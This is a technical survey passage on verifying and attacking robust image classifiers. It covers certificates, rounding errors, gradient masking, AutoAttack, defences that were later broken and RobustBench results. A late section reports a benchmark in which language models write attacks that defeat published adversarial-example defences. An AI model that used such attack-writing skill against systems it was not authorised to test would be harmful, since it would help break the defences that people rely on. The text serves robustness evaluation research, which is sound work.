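Even the best verifiers can fail to settle some checks on networks from certified training. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks, all trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN checked each one on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 5% of the checks across the six networks ran out of time. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one of the networks reached 83.5% clean and 66.0% certified accuracy, compared with 79.2% and 65.1% for AD-CERT. The competition used 60 of these checks, chosen to include many slow ones, and the winner settled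 38.

### Five certificates for one input

At (1, 0.2) in the small network, five methods prove these l∞ radii:

| Certificate | Radius | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0.15 | Norms once per network, then one forward pass per input |
| Linear region | 0.15 | Gradient of every hidden unit at the input |
| Interval bounds | 0.18 | About two forward passes per radius |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.2625 | Bounds on every unit, then one linear program per rival class |
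| Branch and bound | 0.30 | Up to 2ᵏ subproblems per rival class for k unstable units |

The first two methods give a radius directly. The others check whether one chosen radius can be certified, so finding the largest such radius takes repeated trials.

Using intervals instead of layer norms gives bounds specific to the input rather than a single number for the whole network, with almost no extra computation. The triangle relaxation also accounts for the inputs that units share. It requires much more computation in a deep network, because every hidden unit needs its own tight bounds before the final linear program can start. Wong and Kolter's backward pass gives the same 0.2625 here without a linear-program solver, but its bound can be looser in general. Finding the exact radius takes one split in this example but can take exponentially many in a large network.

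The ranking depends on the input. At (0.6, 0.7), only unit 1 is active, and both units keep their state at every radius below 0.30. All the methods except the product of layer norms then certify the exact radius of 0.30.

On networks not trained for verification, fast bounds can fall much further below the exact radius than they do here. Tjeng and colleagues compared several bounds with the exact radius on small MNIST networks, and under l∞ the best was less than half the true value. Exact verification also shows that attacks can overestimate robust accuracy. For one network at radius 0.4, PGD left 60.8% of test images correctly classified, but the true robust accuracy was 51.0%.

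### Reporting the result

When a complete verifier runs out of time, the image is undecided. Xiao and colleagues count such images as not proved, which keeps certified accuracy a valid lower bound. The undecided share still belongs in the report, because it can change a comparison. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, both at 2/255, show this:

| Network | Clean | Proved | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
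|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |

The standard network has clearly higher certified accuracy than the wider one. But the wider network may be more robust, and its certified accuracy may be lower only because its robustness is harder to verify.

A result that others can compare states at least the following:

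- the norm, the radius and whether perturbed pixels must stay in the valid range;
- the number of test images and how they were chosen;
- the verifier, its hardware and the time limit per image;
- the shares proved, refuted and undecided, along with clean accuracy.

The sampling error depends on the number of images. If 60% of 1,000 randomly chosen images are certified, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. It is about 1 point with 10,000 images and almost 10 points with 100.

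A long verification time limit is often unnecessary for comparing methods. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left their CIFAR-10 Pareto fronts unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours. Tiny ImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. The limit matters more when the aim is to measure one network's robustness, because every undecided image widens the range of possible values.

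### Rounding errors, bugs and the deployed model

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, and 1 if the subtraction comes first. Processors and software libraries add a layer's terms in different orders, so a margin very close to zero can be positive on one machine and negative on another.

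The competition's rule for this requires a counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers recompute its output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in such borderline cases depends on the implementation.

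For ordinary networks, the rounding error is usually tiny compared with the margin. Rounding is a greater danger when someone else supplies the network, since Murray's constructions show that a network can be built to exploit it. Some tools, such as PyRAT, account for rounding when they run on an ordinary processor. With other tools, a simple precaution is to accept a proof only if the lower bound on the margin exceeds a generous allowance for rounding error.

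The certificate covers only the file that the verifier read. If engineers later store the weights with fewer bits, or merge layers to make the network faster, they have a different function and need a new proof. The proof does not cover resizing or decompressing an image before it reaches the network, unless the verified model includes that step.

Verifiers contain bugs. The organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. The winner had one and Agate had 955, but a late bug had corrupted the counterexamples Agate wrote out. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

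A false proof is hard to notice when no one knows the right answer. On 200 vision transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported a proof for every one, while the winner proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded, so the results can't show whether ACT was the better verifier or had reported false proofs. SoundnessBench, another benchmark in the competition, addresses this by planting counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

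### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure and may provide "security theater". Their main point is that a certificate shows only that the decision is constant around an input, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy counts only correct decisions, which is possible on a test set because the labels are known. In use, the label is unknown and the input may already have been attacked.

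An attacked input can have a certified radius even when the small network misclassifies it. Lowering both coordinates of the input (1, 0.2) by 0.40 gives (0.6, −0.2), where the rival class leads by 0.3. Dividing this lead by the network's Lipschitz constant of 3 gives the wrong decision a certified radius of 0.10.

One reply to this objection is that the size of the certificate matters. If an attack of size t changed the decision, the original input lies at distance t and has a different decision, so no valid certificate at the attacked input can exceed t. In the example, the certificate is 0.10 and the attack size is 0.40. A certificate larger than the attacker's assumed budget therefore proves that no attack within that budget changed the decision. Cullen and colleagues' conclusion that only a missing certificate gives reliable information is too strong, but their objection still holds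 when the attacker exceeds the budget or the network was wrong about the original input.

A certificate is also limited to perturbations that are small in the chosen norm. An l∞ certificate of 8/255 does not cover changing one pixel from black to white. An l2 certificate also implies an l∞ guarantee, but this weakens as the number of inputs grows. The small network's exact l2 radius of 0.40 still guarantees 0.28 under l∞, where the true radius is 0.30, but on CIFAR-10 the radius shrinks by a factor of 55. Cullen and colleagues add that rotations and shifts usually fall outside any such norm ball. Certifying several norms at once, as MMR-Universal does, partly addresses these limits but considerably reduces clean accuracy.

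They also warn that certificates help attackers by showing where no adversarial example exists, and they recommend restricting access to the certificates. This restriction matters if the attacker can only query the model, but an attacker who knows the weights, as in the threat model used here, can compute the same certificates.

Cullen and colleagues consider two further replies. The first is that partial protection is still an improvement. They accept this, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other defences. The second is that certification is still basic research for specialists, who understand its limits. They answer that managers and customers without that training will also rely on the results. Both answers are predictions about how people behave, and the paper supports them by analogy with privacy guarantees, not with cases in which a certificate misled someone. The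 predictions are still plausible, particularly where a supplier advertises a model as certified without stating the norm, the radius and the share of inputs covered.

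## Attacking the trained network

If no verifier can certify a network, accuracy under attack is the only available measure of its robustness, and any flaw in the attack raises the reported accuracy.

### Signs of gradient masking

Under gradient masking, the gradients that an attacker computes are useless, although adversarial inputs still exist. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that such defences are easy to get around, because the attacker can compute adversarial images on a different network and transfer them. Several results give masking away:

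- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. Many small steps can reach any point that one large step can, so with useful gradients the iterative attack should do at least as well. (Catastrophic overfitting produces the opposite pattern, in which the one-step attack fails and the iterative one succeeds.)
- A black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs, succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which also uses its gradients.
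- Accuracy does not fall towards zero as the radius grows. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image's l∞ perturbation set of radius 0.5 contains the same uniform grey image. The network gives that image a single class, so its true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes, is at most 10%. A higher attacked accuracy at that radius proves that the attack is failing.
- The result changes greatly with the number of steps, the step size or the number of random starts.

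An attack can be weak without showing any of these signs. A moderate gap in accuracy between a quick attack and a thorough one is normal. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested a public, adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255 and measured 40.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 35.0% under AutoAttack. For a Swin Transformer the figures were 59.3% and 56.2%.

### Masking in the small network

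Masking can occur in a ReLU network not designed to resist attack. At the input (0.6, 0.7) in the small network, z₁ = 0.9 and z₂ = −0.6, so only unit 1 is active. Under l∞, the margin reaches zero at distance 0.30, but only because both class outputs are zero there. The rival class has the larger output only at distances above 0.70. Between these distances the classes can tie, and software usually breaks ties by choosing the class listed first.

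Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate of the input by up to 0.80 and succeeds only if the rival class scores strictly higher than the correct class. Starting from the clean input, PGD lowers both coordinates equally until it reaches (0.3, 0.4), where unit 1 switches off and the gradient becomes zero. The attack stops there with the two classes tied, even though the allowed range includes (0.5, −0.1), where the rival class leads by 0.1.

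Random starts solve the problem. Unit 2 is active in about 20% of the perturbation set, and with small steps PGD succeeds from every starting point there, because lowering both inputs equally reduces z₁ and leaves z₂ unchanged. One random start therefore succeeds about one time in five, and twenty starts succeed with a probability of about 99%. Even blind guessing works, since about 0.6% of the perturbation set is adversarial and 5,000 random points would almost certainly include an example. So a black-box attack beats PGD from the clean input, which is one of the signs of masking. (With 3,072 inputs blind guessing is hopeless, and a black-box attack needs a better search.)

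### The choice of loss

PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1)∇f_y + Σ p_s ∇f_s,

where p_y is the predicted probability of the correct class and the sum runs over its rivals. Scaling up the outputs makes this gradient tiny, and rounding can then make it point the wrong way.

Multiplying the small network's outputs by 50 raises the margin at (1, 0.2) to 45 but leaves the true radius at 0.30. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1, so the first term of the gradient disappears. The rival's probability, about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, does not round to zero, so the computed gradient points along the gradient of the rival's output alone, (1, −1). With a radius of 0.40, PGD from the clean input then raises x₁ and lowers x₂ until it gets stuck at (1.4, −0.2), where the unscaled margin is still 0.5. An attack that lowers the margin directly moves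 to (0.6, −0.2), where the unscaled margin is −0.3.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a similar problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing the outputs by a constant before the attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

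They propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR) as an alternative loss. (Logits are the class outputs before their conversion to probabilities.) It is

−(f_y − largest other output) / (largest output − third-largest output).

If the outputs are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the outputs by ten, or adding the same number to each, does not change the loss. The loss is positive only when the decision is wrong. It needs at least three classes, so an attack on a two-class network like the small one must use the plain margin instead.

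### AutoAttack and its four components

Croce and Hein also replaced PGD's fixed step size. They observed that with a fixed step the loss soon stops rising, so a large number of iterations says little about an attack's strength. Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step as follows:

1. Start with a step of 2ε, the full width of the perturbation set, and add momentum, so that each move keeps a quarter of the previous one.
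2. Check progress at fixed points, which in a run of 100 iterations are iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step was not halved then.
4. After halving the step, continue from the best point found so far.

The large early steps explore the perturbation set, and the smaller later ones refine the best result. Croce and Hein compared APGD with ordinary PGD on 43 networks trained for l∞ robustness. The table gives the average accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The PGD column shows results for the fixed-step version that most often did best.

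| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss mattered more than adapting the step size. The margin and DLR losses did about equally well on average, but on individual networks the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack combines APGD with two older attacks, and each of its four components covers a different weakness:

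- *APGD on cross-entropy* runs for 100 iterations from one start. It is the quickest of the four and breaks most of the images that are easy to break.
- *Targeted APGD on the DLR loss* tries nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 iterations for each. It handles scaled outputs, and it also finds cases where the easiest class to reach is not the one that scores highest at the clean image.
- *Targeted FAB* looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius. At each step it treats the network as linear and moves towards the resulting decision boundary, so the scale of the outputs doesn't matter. It also tries nine classes.
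- *Square Attack* changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, so each attack needs to run only on the images that survived the previous ones. FAB seems to add the least for strong models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves it out because it posed no threat to the networks tested there.

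Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10 points for 13 models. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack results are still subject to sampling error. The documentation of the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) demonstrates two of the attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classifies 46 correctly. APGD on cross-entropy succeeds on 19 of these and APGD on the DLR loss on one more, which leaves a robust accuracy of 52%. On the leaderboard, the same network has a robust accuracy of 59.53% under all four attacks. The small sample therefore gave a figure more than 7 points too low, even with fewer attacks.

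### Adapting the attack to the penalty

AutoAttack applies the same procedure to every network. An adaptive attack is tailored to the defence, so it has to be changed for each kind of penalty.

Training can lower an input-gradient or Jacobian penalty by changing the scale of the outputs. The attack should therefore use the margin or DLR loss, or be run several times with the outputs divided by a different constant each time. The constant should not affect the measured accuracy, and if it does, the lowest accuracy is the one to report.

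Most local linearity penalties check only one direction or a few points, so the loss may still be sharply kinked elsewhere in the perturbation set. A suitable attack uses many random starts and includes some runs with very large steps. In Croce and Hein's comparison, ordinary PGD beat APGD mainly on networks with gradient masking, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. Perturbations smaller than the training radius are also worth testing, because catastrophic overfitting can leave a network more vulnerable to small perturbations than to large ones.

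When a network is certified with a Lipschitz bound, an attack also tests the certificate. A single adversarial input inside a certified radius proves that the bound or the code is wrong. The attack must use the same norm as the certificate and should concentrate on inputs whose certified radius is only just large enough to cover the perturbations being tested.

*Penalties on linear regions and unstable units.* MMR and the ReLU-stability loss make the gradient at the input exact over a larger area, but that gradient gives no information about the network outside the input's linear region. The attack should also start from points in other regions, or search the regions directly.

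Training on output bounds switches many units off, which can produce zero gradients like those in the small network. Random starts and Square Attack help, and a complete verifier can find counterexamples that gradient attacks miss. The certified accuracy also limits how much further a better attack could lower the measured accuracy. For a public CROWN-IBP network on CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy, so no attack can lower the first figure by more than 0.4 points.

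A direct search across linear regions uses the fact that the network is affine on each one. For a fixed activation pattern, the region, the l∞ ball and the condition that a rival leads are all sets of linear constraints. A linear program therefore finds the nearest adversarial input in that region, if there is one. The search runs as follows:

1. Take the activation pattern at the clean input or at a random point nearby.
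2. Solve the linear program for each rival class, and keep the smallest perturbation found.
3. Move to another region, for example by switching one unit or by sampling a point near the best solution so far.
4. Repeat until the time runs out.

At (0.6, 0.7) in the small network, the two regions where unit 2 is inactive contain no input where the rival class has a strictly higher score. The two regions where it is active both give the correct distance, 0.70. A deep network has too many regions to check, so the search can still miss the nearest adversarial input. Croce and colleagues tested MMR with an attack of this kind, as well as with PGD and the mixed-integer program.

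### Logit pairing

Logit pairing is a regulariser that seemed to make networks robust until others tested them with stronger attacks. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan and colleagues, 2018) proposed two penalties. Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two clean images. Adversarial logit pairing combines adversarial training with a penalty on the difference between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version. Kannan and colleagues also tried logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the logits.

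Clean logit pairing needed hardly any extra computation and, on two datasets, resisted black-box PGD almost as well as adversarial training. On ImageNet, a network with adversarial logit pairing kept 27.9% accuracy under white-box PGD, the best result at the time.

There was reason to doubt the two penalties that take less computation, because neither involves a perturbed image or a slope. Training can lower both by shrinking all the outputs, which doesn't change the network's decisions or the robust radius of any image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, calls the robustness from clean logit pairing alone surprising.

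Four months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reduced the ImageNet network's accuracy from 27.9% to 0.6% under the same threat model. The attack was still PGD, but with many more steps.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) then examined all three penalties and concluded that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing only made it harder for gradient attacks to find adversarial inputs, without making the network robust. Adversarial logit pairing could provide some robustness, especially together with adversarial training, but much less than the original paper had claimed. The measured accuracy also depended strongly on the settings of PGD, so a single PGD result could lead to the wrong conclusion about a defence.

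### Broken defences

Many other defences have failed in the same way. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences have been shown to be ineffective, including eight that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 and thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. Athalye and colleagues identified gradient masking, which they called obfuscated gradients, as a common cause. Several of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke came from papers that had already tried adaptive attacks, so calling an attack adaptive does not show that it is strong enough.

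RobustBench reduces the problem by restricting which defences it accepts. The network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, use no randomness, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. An ordinary ReLU classifier satisfies the rules, although its gradient can be zero at some inputs.

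The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which have removed several apparent gains in robustness. The next table covers three networks that each add a component to an existing robust model. MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of a network's internal features from their average, and a neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

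| Added component | Original model, best known attack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Measured with AutoAttack, the components added between 1.0 and 4.7 points. Under the adaptive attacks, all three networks scored lower than the models they started from. The attack on MeanSparse replaced the component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The attack on the neural ODE network needed only APGD images made on the original model.

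Later papers do not always include such corrections. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, still names the first MeanSparse network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model and gives its accuracy as 75.28%.

Random restarts can matter as much as the choice of gradient. The leaderboard defence k-winners-take-all replaces ReLU with a function that keeps only the largest values in each layer, so its outputs jump as the input changes. The defended network's accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one restart of APGD. A separate adaptive evaluation reduced the accuracy of a different network with this defence to 0.16%.

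### The Carlini–Wagner attack against exact radii

An attack's error can be measured directly only when the true robust radius is known. Croce and colleagues used MMR to train a traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, then used the linear-region theorem to find the exact l2 radius for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images.

They compared these radii with the results of the Carlini–Wagner attack, then one of the strongest. It looks for the shortest successful perturbation by minimising the squared length of the perturbation plus a multiple of the margin, and it tries several multiples. The perturbations it found were too long in many cases:

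- at least 10% too long for 2,330 images, or 18.5%;
- at least 20% too long for 1,145 images, or 9.1%;
- 235% too long in the worst case.

These images should have been easy to attack, because the network is affine between each image and its nearest adversarial input, so the gradient of the margin at the clean image already points there. The attack also took 16,327 seconds, while the exact calculation took 1,701.

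Overestimating an image's robust radius changes attacked accuracy only when the test radius lies between the exact value and the attack's estimate. If the exact radius is 0.19 and the attack finds 0.21, the image wrongly counts as robust at 0.20 but is correctly counted as vulnerable at 0.25. An error of 10% therefore matters only for images close to the chosen radius, and the attack was within 10% on more than four fifths of the images. The comparison shows that the distance an attack finds for a single image can be badly wrong even when no one has tried to hide the gradients. It covers only one small network and one attack, so it doesn't show how much AutoAttack would overestimate distances on a deep network.

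### Regularised networks on RobustBench

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under the best known attack at an l∞ radius of 8/255. In April 2026 the leader was an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 that had used 300 million synthetic images. Two months later, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first. These are some of the standings:

| Rank | Training | Clean | Best known attack |
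|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial, with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 69 | LLR | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| 79 | Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 87 | CURE | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| 92 | CROWN-IBP | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| 95 | Manifold regularisation | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| 97 | Jacobian adversarially regularised networks | 93.79% | 0.26% |

None of the leading models relies on regularisation alone. Those that add a penalty apply it during adversarial training. The ninth-placed network, for example, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence in its loss.

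The ranking exaggerates the weakness of LLR and CURE, because the leaders also use larger networks and far more training data. LLR's 52.84% is close to the 53.08% that TRADES, an influential form of adversarial training from the same year, reaches on a network of similar size. LLR's score also supports the view that its robustness is real, because the method predates AutoAttack. CURE uses a ResNet-18 and is further behind the best adversarially trained ResNet-18 without extra data, which reaches 52.48%.

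In the last two rows, the method itself fails. Both networks have high clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Jacobian adversarially regularised networks learn to make their input gradients look like real images, and the 0.26% shows that such gradients do not by themselves make a network robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did get substantial robustness from edge-aligned gradients, so the way training shapes the gradient clearly matters.

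The leaderboard may no longer reflect the state of the art. VanillaBench counted 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 l∞ ranking, none from after 2024.

### Attacks written by language models

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, which is one reason weak evaluations get published. AutoAdvExBench measures whether a language model can design one. The model receives a description of the defence, usually the original paper, and the defence's code. It must write a program that produces adversarial images, and the score depends only on whether the defended network misclassifies them.

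Carlini and colleagues narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code. They got only 46 of these to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of those 46 papers, plus 24 defences from a self-study course that rewrites published methods in simple, readable code.

In the published version, Carlini and colleagues report these success rates:

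| Attacker | Course exercises | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from understanding and running messy research code, not only from the mathematics of the attack.

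Success on the benchmark does not prove that the defence itself is broken, because some implementations are simplified or use poor settings. The agents may also have seen published attacks on some of the defences during training, but this probably had little effect on the early results, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper barely improved its success rate.

No later scores appear to have been published, and the latest model in the public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude Sonnet 3.7. Language models have improved greatly since then, so 37% probably understates what they can do now. Anyone evaluating a defence can easily add to the usual tests by asking a current model to write an attack on it. If the attack succeeds, anyone can confirm that the defence fails by checking the adversarial images, though a failed attempt is only weak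 evidence of robustness.

### An evaluation checklist

1. Check that every adversarial image respects the stated norm, radius and pixel range.
2. Run the full AutoAttack on at least 1,000 randomly chosen images, and on several training runs if the method is unstable.
3. Add an attack designed for the penalty, with the margin or DLR loss, many random starts and several step sizes.
4. Increase the number of steps and restarts until the accuracy stops falling.
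5. Transfer adversarial images from an undefended network and from an adversarially trained one.
6. Plot accuracy against the radius. It should never rise, and at an l∞ radius of 0.5 it should be no higher than the share of the most common class.
7. Count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, and report the result next to the clean and certified accuracy.
8. Publish the weights and code so that others can try stronger attacks.
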